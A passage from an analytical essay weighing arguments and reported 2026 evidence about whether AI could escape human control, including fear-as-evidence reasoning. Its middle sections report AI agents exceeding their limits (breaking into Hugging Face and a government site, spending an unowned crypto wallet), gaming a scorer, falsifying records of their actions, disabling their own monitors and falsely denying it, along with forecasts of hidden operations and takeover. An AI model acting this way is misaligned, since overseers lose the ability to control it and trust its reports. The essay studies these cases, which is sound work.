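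Losses of this kind would prevent an unlimited explosion, but they might not make anyone safe. At five times the usual speed, ten years of progress would take two. The bottleneck could also shrink if companies under pressure from rivals let AI make more of the decisions.

Lambert's point about uneven skills may matter more. If AI lacks the intuition to see which new approaches are worth trying, faster research will make it even better at mathematics and programming without giving it that intuition. He writes that an explosion would need efficiency gains that build on one another and make models much smaller and cheaper, and that these have not appeared. He was writing in September, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. A doubling is compatible with both lossy and runaway self-improvement. It would count against Lambert's view if the speed-up kept growing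 from one generation to the next, and in favour of it if the speed-up levelled off.

One of Lambert's readers objected that people don't need to settle this before worrying, because the break-in at Hugging Face showed a substantial risk of losing control of existing models. Lambert also worries about such failures. He thinks AI companies aren't watching their models closely enough and sees attacks on critical infrastructure as a serious risk, but considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

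Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave three days of talks and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November, after METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, he said that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

People who expect a rapid takeoff can respond that an AI with uneven skills could still start one. Mowshowitz argues that developers could use an AI that surpasses people only at AI research to quickly build one that surpasses top experts at all office work. But AI research requires judgement about which ideas to pursue, so Lambert's objection applies unless AI acquires that judgement too.

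Christiano's forecast is alarming, but "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, considers a loss of human control during 2027 realistic but unlikely. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of that year at somewhat under 50 per cent, and he worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027.

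### Whether software could defeat people

Cantrill's main objection is about the physical world. He developed it in *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023), a conference talk he gave three years before his essay on the September warnings. He says that every story of extinction depends on an AI engineering some terrible weapon, and that engineering takes means of production as well as intelligence. He adds that an AI has no arms or legs, which matters a great deal if the task is to kill every human being.

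His evidence comes from Oxide, the computer company he co-founded, which designed a new kind of server almost from scratch. At one point the main processor kept restarting after 1.25 seconds. The engineers checked their design, and the power supply looked excellent, even when tested with the manufacturer's own tool. After weeks of desperate experiments, they discovered that a voltage regulator was setting the voltage correctly but not sending the processor a message to confirm it. In another case, a network card worked only some of the time until they learned that it had to be reset twice. For years, the built-in software in other computers had hidden this problem by doing a double reset.

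Cantrill argues that even a brilliant mind could not have reasoned its way to these answers, because the documentation was wrong and some of the fixes should not have worked. He credits his team's resilience, curiosity and teamwork, and he thinks a new biological weapon would be much harder to make than a server.

This is a good argument that an AI couldn't design a perfect weapon just by thinking for an afternoon, but it is less convincing for an AI that can experiment. Cantrill's engineers succeeded by trying things, watching what happened and refusing to give up, and the models that broke into the Zero Energy network in 2026 did much the same with software. In 2023 he could say that computer programs lacked drive and teamwork, but Lambert now describes models that developers train to coordinate, record their progress and be extremely persistent. These traits are not the human virtues Cantrill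 had in mind, but they might serve the same purpose in debugging.

The hardware obstacle is harder to overcome. Someone had to solder wires to Oxide's circuit board, and an AI would have to get people or machines to do such work. This is possible in principle, because software can send messages, pay for work and control machinery. An AI could hire, persuade or deceive people who didn't know what they were contributing to. But each helper might notice something wrong and raise the alarm. If each of 100 people independently had a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that nobody would is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With 500 people it is about 0.004 per cent.

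Secret projects therefore become much riskier as they grow, which supports Cantrill's view. But this calculation applies only if AI has to hide what it is doing. If people willingly put AI in charge of factories, power grids and companies because it runs them well, as Alexander expects, it could openly acquire the means to harm people. Cantrill is right that AI has only as much agency in the physical world as people permit, but companies have strong commercial reasons to permit more every year.

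Marcus presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. But he says that even if it had a motive to kill everyone and people could not unplug it, someone would still have to explain how the whole species would die. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds it unconvincing on this point. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

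A common reply is that the weaker side can't expect to know how it will lose. A beginner playing Stockfish can be sure he will lose, but he can't predict the program's moves. If he could, he would play as well as it does. So it would be unreasonable to demand that people who say a superintelligence would win also say exactly how.

The chess comparison works only if intelligence would matter as much in a real conflict as it does in chess. Chess players start with equal forces, see the whole position and follow the same fixed rules. A human with enough extra pieces beats the program, however much better it plays. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with eight billion people, nearly all the world's machinery and control of the electricity supply. Someone who thinks AI would win anyway doesn't have to name its moves, but does have to explain why its greater intelligence would outweigh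 these human advantages. Marcus's objection to the claim that everyone would die therefore still stands.

### Losing power without dying

Catastrophic loss of control doesn't require everyone to die. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, the point when AI is visibly in charge, and the point when everyone is dead. These could be years apart, and the last might never come. An AI that sought power for some other purpose could leave people alive once they were unable to interfere. Marcus's question about annihilation is a strong objection to Coxon's and Hubinger's statements about extinction, but it does little to address the fear that people will permanently lose power.

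In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that superintelligence poses no existential risk. He sees the basic problem as the power such a system would confer, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He may well be right, but a disaster that people cause deliberately with an obedient AI is not a loss of control in the sense used here, so evidence for one risk shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the other.

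Pinker's point about electricity and chips is also a better argument against extinction than against humans losing power to AI. An AI that depends on human workers to keep its computers running has a strong reason not to kill them, so this dependence gives some protection against extinction, at least until machines can do the same work. It gives much less protection against losing power. Workers could in theory shut down the power stations, but they would need to agree that something was wrong and act together, and their own hospitals and food supplies might depend on the same electricity. Human rulers have often kept control for generations over people whose labour they needed.

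## What recorded misbehaviour by AI agents shows

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies, spent money that wasn't theirs and switched off alarms without anyone asking them to. The people responsible often found out weeks or months later. These cases are evidence about whether an AI would act against people's wishes and whether people would catch it. Capability scores provide little evidence about either.

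Recorded misbehaviour could more than double the total in the earlier four-factor illustration, which capability gains alone raised to about 4 per cent. Suppose the recorded cases are twice as likely if future AI will have wayward aims as they are if it won't, and twice as likely if containment will fail as they are if it will hold. Both factors then rise from 0.3 to 0.46, and the total rises to 9.6 per cent.

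However, those factors describe AI that can permanently escape human control, which today's agents cannot do. A case from 2026 counts as evidence only to the extent that its cause will still be present in much stronger systems, and people disagree about what the cause was.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Investigators have examined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, more closely than any other case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI reading transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact confidential details.

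OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises and intended each agent to work alone. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible because of a design oversight. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found traces of one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

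By then the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and most joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few acted on scruples. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. About 7 per cent of the agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, although the falsifications the investigators found were only small, obvious tests of the method.

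OpenAI had a warning before the attack, when agents' activity caused an outage in early July. The company investigated, dealt with a weakness it found and wiped the affected system. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realize their models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

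It isn't clear how much human oversight helped end the attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### Cases that surfaced months later

OpenAI then began to publish other cases of misbehaviour, and by mid-October there were 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. It justified this by saying it had found the details in public, and later reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".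 Both agents questioned at some point whether their actions were ethical.

The small number of cases from after June isn't yet good evidence of improvement. OpenAI took until August or September to notice three of the four June cases it added in October. With similar delays, misbehaviour from late summer might not have been noticed by mid-October. OpenAI has tightened its security and extended its monitoring since the summer, so a real decline is also possible.

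Outside researchers also uncovered an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The cases that companies publish voluntarily can therefore give only a minimum count.

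In October, OpenAI reported two cases of AI agents disabling their own monitoring. A user had told one agent to search the workplace chat app without sending messages. The agent treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Another agent removed its own monitor while moving a program, to match an example it was copying, and then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. It had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

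### Unknown rates and fainter traces

Published incidents don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Tests under fixed conditions can measure rates, but short tests may miss some misbehaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, notes that some behaviour emerges only over long periods with conflicting instructions or repeated interactions. The July agents took about three days to go from their first message to a full-scale attack.

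Misbehaviour may also become harder to see. Researchers often examine the reasoning a model writes as it works, but according to CSIS, recent work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that future models may learn to leave out, shape or hide it. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI evaluated its model Astra, it found that the written reasoning could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

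When a model's written reasoning reveals less, people lose a way to find out whether it is hiding something, though it isn't necessarily doing so. The Hugging Face investigators could study the agents' motives because the agents wrote so much down. Investigators of the next incident may have much less written reasoning to study.

### Four explanations of the same events

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the attack an early stage of losing control. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier. Single agents had edited a test or looked at an answer file in the earlier cases, whereas more than a thousand agents cooperated in July on projects that outlasted individual agents.

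Cotra thinks the best agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. The operation could draw in newer models and corrupt the systems meant to detect it while the company handed over more of its work. Her forecast is about ability, so it could be right even if no such operation happens by then. If she is also right about how agents' tendencies are changing, investigators should start to find agents that hide from people and try to keep running after their tasks end.

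The July agents did little of either. They mostly wanted to deceive a scoring program, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. Some ended their own runs early to gain information for the others, which fits poorly with the power-seeking argument's prediction that agents tend to protect their own survival. The agents' reasons for joining the attack fit that argument better. An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave and found that 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials, which would be useful for many purposes.

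Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that the agents were trying too hard to do what people had asked. He writes that agent swarms like this one are attempting an assigned task with skills that nobody knew they had. He calls this "a huge win" because the AIs are, in a loose sense, following orders. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, says training could produce such persistence when a scoring program fails to detect a cheat and rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time.

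If over-persistence is the whole explanation, misbehaviour should occur mostly on very hard or impossible tasks, stop when the task ends, and decline as companies improve their scoring. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* gives some support for this explanation, reporting that the two companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes and tasks so hard that agents resorted to cheating.

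But the instructions for the July exercises prohibited the methods the agents used, so the agents were pursuing a score rather than following orders. Many also helped other agents even when this lowered their own scores. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training agents to collaborate might have caused this, which would make it less mysterious. The October cases are harder to explain because they happened during routine coding jobs, and the agent's false denial that it had removed the monitor did not help it finish its work.

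Over-persistence isn't reassuring even if it explains all the recorded misbehaviour. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a model shows the most classic alignment failure when it gets around its restrictions to finish a task, knowing that the user wouldn't want this. One of Lambert's readers objected that any AI in wide use will eventually receive mistaken or malicious instructions, so the ability to carry them out persistently can itself do harm.

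Newport blames the summer's attacks on reckless experiments. He compares these to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. If the companies carry on as they are, he expects more "cyber mayhem" but not catastrophe, and he thinks ordinary research precautions would prevent the mayhem.

Some evidence supports him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that three of Anthropic's cases and one at a social network company came from the same contractor's mistake, which gave models internet access during tests. Defense One (2026) quotes a company statement that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs in the ordinary ChatGPT setup. The remaining risk depends on the original rate and on how many agents are running.

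The October cases fit Newport's account less well too, because those agents were doing internal coding work rather than hacking tests. There are also signs of milder misbehaviour in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, although its author cautions that he often gives them difficult, hard-to-check tasks, which make such faults more common and more visible. In *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critic of the company argues that the carelessness lies in its training methods. An earlier model began flattering users because OpenAI had trained it on their thumbs-up ratings. If the critic is right, stronger containment of experiments would limit the damage but would not remove the models' tendency to misbehave.

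The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, calls the fear that machines will come alive, resent being exploited and wipe people out "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He compares chatbots to dogs that can bark but not bite, though he considers agents different. He wants people to focus instead on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

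On that view, the incidents show that a powerful new product can injure third parties, not that it has turned against humanity. People should then expect break-ins and lawsuits to increase until companies have to pay for the damage, and then to decline. Kaplan is right that nothing in the record suggests resentment or a wish to harm people. But the agents attacked Hugging Face without either, so machines may not stay under control even if they never come alive. Manufacturers can also usually find out why a product failed, whereas OpenAI couldn't satisfactorily explain why its agents had disabled their monitors.

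More than one of these explanations may be true, because a careless experiment can still expose a real tendency. The most useful future evidence would come from agents doing ordinary, achievable work with all the usual safeguards on. If they still disable monitors and mislead people, neither impossible tasks nor reckless testing can be the main cause.

### The signing chimpanzees

Before the incidents of 2026, most evidence that AI might secretly work against people came from laboratory tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird". Her admirers thought she had invented a word, but she may have just named two things in front of her. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found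 that many of Nim's signs copied ones the teachers had just made.

Summerfield and his colleagues think research on AI scheming is repeating these mistakes. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes and often lacks control conditions, in which researchers change one thing to see whether the behaviour disappears. They also object that researchers describe models as if they had human motives, calling an output a "threat" or a "lie" before ruling out simpler explanations.

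The complaint about anecdotes applies only partly to the Hugging Face incident, because it wasn't staged, the victim was a real company, and the evidence runs to more than a thousand long transcripts. But collections of incidents are still poor samples. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports and three from OpenAI. Anthropic may publish more, so these counts don't show how often each company's models misbehave.

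The lack of experimental controls remains a serious problem. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. This suggests that the board strongly influenced them, but the agents that found it had often been looking for a way to cheat. A proper experiment would give the same model possible and impossible tasks, with and without the board. The investigators could not run this experiment on the main model involved because OpenAI had taken it out of use.

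The warning about motives still applies. Wijk and colleagues write of agents' "altruism" and "excitement", and the agents wrote plenty that encourages this reading, such as "OH MY GOD!" when one discovered the others. But a language model learns from human writing, so it may produce such phrases whether or not it has anything like excitement. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

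However, the agents' case differs from the apes' in one important way, because what the agents did matters even if they had no motives at all. If Washoe didn't mean "water bird", there was no new word and little left to explain, whereas the agents broke into Hugging Face whatever their motives. Their actions, and how late people noticed them, are enough to judge whether people had control. Motives do matter for predicting what stronger agents will do, but the evidence about motives is the weakest.

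### How much the cases support

The cases prove that an AI agent can escape temporarily. They also make a large accident look more likely than it did a year ago, because agents harmed outsiders without being told to and their developers noticed late. But the known damage is mostly stolen data, intrusions and unauthorized changes to computer systems, not deaths.

For a permanent loss of control, AI would have to hold on to power after people noticed and tried to take it back. The July agents did very little of this. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some reported the loss to the message board, and at least one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI later shut down the main model involved. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the company also paused the training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it built new safeguards. So the agents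 were hard to notice but fairly easy to stop, although their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after Hugging Face had shut them out. Agents would be even harder to notice if monitoring became more difficult, and more capable ones might be harder to stop.

How far someone should raise their estimate depends on which explanation they accept. A reader persuaded by Newport might think the cases provide no evidence about the aims of future AI, but are twice as likely if containment will eventually fail as if it will hold. In the four-factor illustration, that raises the probability of catastrophe from about 4 per cent to 6 per cent. A reader persuaded by Cotra might think the cases are four times as likely if future AI will have wayward aims, and twice as likely if containment will fail, which raises the probability to 13 per cent. Neither reader has learned much about whether a catastrophe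 would kill everyone, because no agent in these cases tried to kill anyone or had an obvious way to do it.

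## Whether fear is evidence

Most critics accept that the people who build AI are sincerely afraid of it, but doubt that this fear gives anyone else a reason to believe in the danger. A researcher's fear might come from something outsiders can investigate, such as a break-in at a company, but it might also come from a persuasive colleague or a film.

### How fear spreads

Cantrill opens his essay, published on The Observation Deck, by confessing to a prank. Shortly before final exams in his first year at university, he and some friends walked into a crowded computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and switched off computers, and some lost their work. When the friends admitted the prank, some students didn't believe them.

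Cantrill thinks people become more afraid than the evidence warrants because they can't check most technical warnings themselves and have to trust experts. Those experts may only be repeating a fear they picked up from someone else, as he thinks Coxon probably was. As more experts repeat it, there seems to be a consensus, and people overlook anyone who disagrees.

In the prank, all 40 people unplugging their computers were reacting to the same announcement, but a student who arrived late might have assumed that many of them had found signs of a virus. Cantrill's friends knew that their warning was false, whereas Coxon and Hubinger believe theirs. But a true warning would have emptied the lab just as quickly, so the speed of the panic was not evidence either way.

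Lichtenberg makes the same point using the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. In a related process, an information cascade, people adopt a belief because many others have accepted it, instead of relying on their own judgement. Each person who does this makes the belief look better supported without adding any information.

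Both processes help to explain why Coxon's warning reached so many people. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, but his post got only about a million views. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen by September, partly because people had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. Nathan Lambert also thinks the year's events had made people more receptive, and adds that fear attracts attention because it is the simplest story and people find it hard to look away.

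These are good explanations for the size of the audience, but they don't explain why AI researchers were afraid, since many of them were issuing warnings when hardly anyone was listening. A more serious possibility is that the researchers spread fear to one another. Lambert thinks that working at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's view of technical progress.

### The missing specifics

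Coxon didn't describe what frightened him in detail, so outsiders couldn't judge it for themselves. Forlini objects that he named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law that would help. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expects terrible policy to result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle on either company.

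The complaint is a fair response to Coxon's accusation that the companies are behaving irresponsibly. Insiders are best placed to document such behavior, so without examples readers have to take his word for it. The complaint is a weaker objection to his forecast, because no leaked email could show that a future superintelligence would kill everyone, and the main arguments for that prediction have been public for years. His thread did lack an explanation of how events such as the break-in at Hugging Face would lead to extinction.

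Forlini doesn't think Coxon did more harm than good. She suggests that by leaving out the details, he may have made it easier for other researchers to speak, because they won't feel they have to prove a case. That may be true, but the public would then hear from more frightened insiders without getting any more reasons it could examine.

Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation "absurd and irresponsible". He complains that AI leaders' fears are vague and unfalsifiable, and that confirmation bias leads them to exaggerate each new incident. He cites GPT-2 as an earlier false alarm because in 2019 Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI considered it too dangerous to release, yet it is feeble by today's standards.

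However, "unfalsifiable" isn't quite right. Sharp himself quotes Amodei's warning in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei specifies both a mechanism and a timeframe. Because he said "could", he may still be able to defend the warning if it doesn't come true, but by September 2027 people should have a much better idea of whether he was right.

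Sharp is more persuasive when he discusses particular disasters. He points out that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that most large financial institutions keep backup records disconnected from their networks. These safeguards make some routes to catastrophe less likely, however frightened anyone is. His description of AI leaders as "jittery and off-putting" has no bearing on whether they are right.

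### How much one frightened person adds

Only the reasons for a person's fear of AI bear directly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose an engineer reads a log in which an agent switches off its own monitor, and she then posts that she is afraid. The log is direct evidence about AI, while her fear is only her reaction to it. Her post is even less direct evidence, because some frightened people keep quiet to protect their careers and some calm people exaggerate to get attention.

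A researcher's fear can be indirect evidence of danger if researchers are more likely to be afraid when the danger is real. Suppose the probability that she is afraid is 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, because the work is unsettling in either case. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who initially put the probability of danger at 5 per cent would raise it to about 7 per cent after learning of her fear, because the odds would change from 1:19 to 1.5:19.

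A public statement of fear is slightly weaker evidence than the fear itself. Suppose half of frightened researchers say publicly that they are afraid, and a tenth of calm ones do too. The probability that a researcher makes such a statement is then 0.46 if the danger is real and 0.34 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.35, and the 5 per cent probability of danger rises only to 6.6 per cent.

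Contagion matters most when people combine the fears of many researchers as evidence. If ten researchers became afraid independently, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, which raises a probability of 5 per cent to 75 per cent. If nine of them caught the fear from the tenth, the probability rises only to about 7 per cent. AI researchers presumably fall between these extremes, because they talk to one another constantly but also see the systems for themselves.

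A person's fear is strong evidence when they would rarely feel it without good cause. The table shows how the fear of three kinds of researcher would change the estimate of someone who starts with a 5 per cent probability of catastrophic loss of control.

| Chance of being afraid if the danger is real | Chance of being afraid if it isn't | Probability of danger if she is afraid | Probability of danger if she is calm |
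|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 34% | 2.7% |

Someone who has feared AI for 20 years belongs near the top of the table, because their continued fear in 2026 is very weak evidence. A security engineer who dismissed 100 earlier scares but is alarmed by this one belongs at the bottom, because their alarm is much stronger evidence. In the middle row, calm is stronger evidence than fear, because most people in that position would be afraid whether or not the danger was real.

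Fear also matters most as evidence when the reasons for it are hidden. Once the engineer publishes the log, readers can judge it directly, and counting her fear as well would mostly count the same evidence twice. If a confidentiality agreement stops her from publishing it, her fear may be the only sign outsiders have that the log exists. So Coxon's critics are right to ask for published details, but a lack of them doesn't show that researchers have no reasons for their fear.

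### What fear responds to

Psychologists have found that fear often depends on things other than the size of a risk. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people estimate how likely and how bad an outcome is, but also feel worry or dread about it. These feelings depend partly on how vivid and how close the outcome seems, so they can conflict with the estimate, and when they do, the feelings often determine what people do. For example, many people dread air crashes even though they know crashes are very unlikely, but feel little fear of car accidents.

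Feelings are especially poor at tracking probability. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, volunteers waited for a possible electric shock while researchers measured their heart rate and skin conductance. The volunteers reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the chance of being shocked made no difference unless it was zero.

Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance rose from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the typical answer rose from $1 to $18 for the $20 loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

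The evidence that strong emotion causes this neglect is weaker than these figures suggest. The participants only imagined the shock. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a replication database, reports that a large project retested the same paper's claim about attractive prizes and found a small effect in the opposite direction.

Sunstein's own experiment was also inconclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, students who read a plain description offered 173 per cent more on average, while those who read a gruesome one offered 81 per cent more. The difference was in the direction he predicted but wasn't statistically significant. Even the students who read the plain description offered far less than ten times as much, so people can handle small probabilities badly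 without being frightened.

These studies tested how people felt or what they would pay, not how well experts estimate the chance of extinction. But they give a reason to doubt that anyone can infer a probability from a feeling. A researcher who believed that AI had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone might feel much the same dread as one who believed the chance was 10 per cent. Fear may therefore be some evidence that researchers take the danger seriously, but it barely supports Hubinger's specific estimate.

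Vivid outcomes can also make people misjudge which risk is larger. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from all causes, which includes terrorism. People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than permanent loss of control, but it is easier to picture and probably more frightening.

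### Whether fear can justify a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's fear can justify her belief that she is in danger. Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, defends the view that it can, in much the way that sight justifies beliefs about the things around her. Someone who sees a red table has a reason to believe there is one without inferring it from anything else, and fear might similarly be a direct experience of something as dangerous. Most defenders of the view say that fear gives only a provisional reason. A person may still be afraid of a spider after learning that it is harmless, but she should no longer trust the fear.

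Michael Brady is the best-known opponent of this view. He points out that it always makes sense to ask someone why she is afraid of a dog, but it would normally be odd to ask why she sees a tree as a tree, so fear seems to need a justification that sight doesn't. He also objects that if fear were itself a reason to believe in the danger, it would help to justify itself.

Monteleone's *Emotional Insight*, a review of Brady's 2013 book, sets out Brady's own view that fear is useful because it seizes a person's attention and makes her look for reasons. Someone terrified of a lion notices its teeth and claws, which are the real evidence of danger. Her fear only stands in for that evidence until she finds it. Once she knows about the teeth and claws, her fear gives her no further reason to believe the lion is dangerous. Likewise, once the engineer knows what is in the log, her fear gives her no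 further reason to believe there is danger.

Mitchell replies that some emotions don't need a further "why", and that the question comes up so often partly because people's emotions can be unclear to them. Even if he is right, fear of an AI catastrophe is a hard case for his view. He notes as a complication that people can fear things that aren't in front of them, such as a doctor's appointment the next day, but a superintelligence that might exist in 2036 is much further from anything a person could perceive.

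Harrison (2021) argues in *Affective justification* that emotions can justify beliefs, but only when a person has learned to respond well. Reliable emotions are not enough. Someone whose fears always happened to be right, but who had no idea why, would be like a clairvoyant with accurate hunches and no reason to trust them.

If a mountain guide has learned from years of avalanches which slopes give way, her unease about a slope deserves respect even before she can explain it. Engineers who have watched thousands of agents at work might have similar instincts about which ones will cheat or tamper with their monitors. But nobody has practice with superintelligence, so the engineers' instincts about human extinction deserve much less weight.

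If Brady is right, the sensible response to fear is to investigate, but Monteleone objects that emotions often distort the search for reasons. His example is a dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him and then looks for ways to shift the blame. Fear could similarly lead researchers to notice every sign of rebellion in a model and overlook duller explanations.

Frightening stories therefore need checking even when the people repeating them are sincere. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 could not solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, so it hired a human online to do it and lied about having a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares his account with transcripts of the experiment and calls it "wildly misleading". The alarm over Hugging Face was better founded, because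 outside investigators read the agents' transcripts and confirmed that the attack happened.

### Frightening claims can be true

It is also a mistake to treat fear as a sign that the warning is false, as some critics do. If a researcher would be just as afraid whether or not the danger were real, her fear doesn't change the probability of danger. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but it isn't evidence that the kitchen is safe. Fear would lower the probability only if people were more likely to be afraid when there was no danger.

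According to President Trump, the fear of rogue AI is a "hoax", and attempts to put limits on AI and data centres are a conspiracy that would help China. The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*, by the management professor Benjamin Dow, points out that Trump gave no evidence of such a plot. Dow thinks people adopt conspiracy theories partly to make sense of uncertainty and to feel secure and in control. Believing that the warnings are a hoax can meet those needs, and so can believing that AI companies are plotting against the public.

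Attacks on Coxon's character similarly fail to address the argument. According to Marcus, people spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a political operative without real evidence. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but objected to this treatment. Even if true, the accusations would at most have made Coxon a less reliable source, without changing what OpenAI's agents did in July.

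### Why people stay calm

The wish to feel safe can also distort judgement. Sunstein quotes the observation, from a study of a flood disaster, that people normally "share an illusion that they are safe". He adds that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic and sometimes dismiss a risk because thinking about it would make them anxious.

People also tend to treat a small enough risk as zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (one in four million) per car trip, and 90 per cent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1.2 per cent.

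Fear can make people avoid information about a danger. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment at a state fair in which visitors watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have an X-ray, although they also cut down on smoking more than the others. Some people who refuse to read about AI risk may be avoiding fear in the same way, even though they look calm to others.

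People who like a technology may also underestimate its dangers. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call this reliance on feelings the affect heuristic, a term that *Risk Perception and Affect* applies to instinctive reactions to danger in general. Under this heuristic, people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. They therefore tend to rate the risks of something beneficial as low, even though a technology can be both useful and dangerous.

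Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, tested this by asking 1,552 people about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Participants who read about large benefits rated the risks lower, and those who read about high risks rated the benefits lower. But reading that the benefits were small didn't make people rate the risks higher. The experiment also didn't establish that feelings caused any of these changes, since people might have reasoned from benefits to risks.

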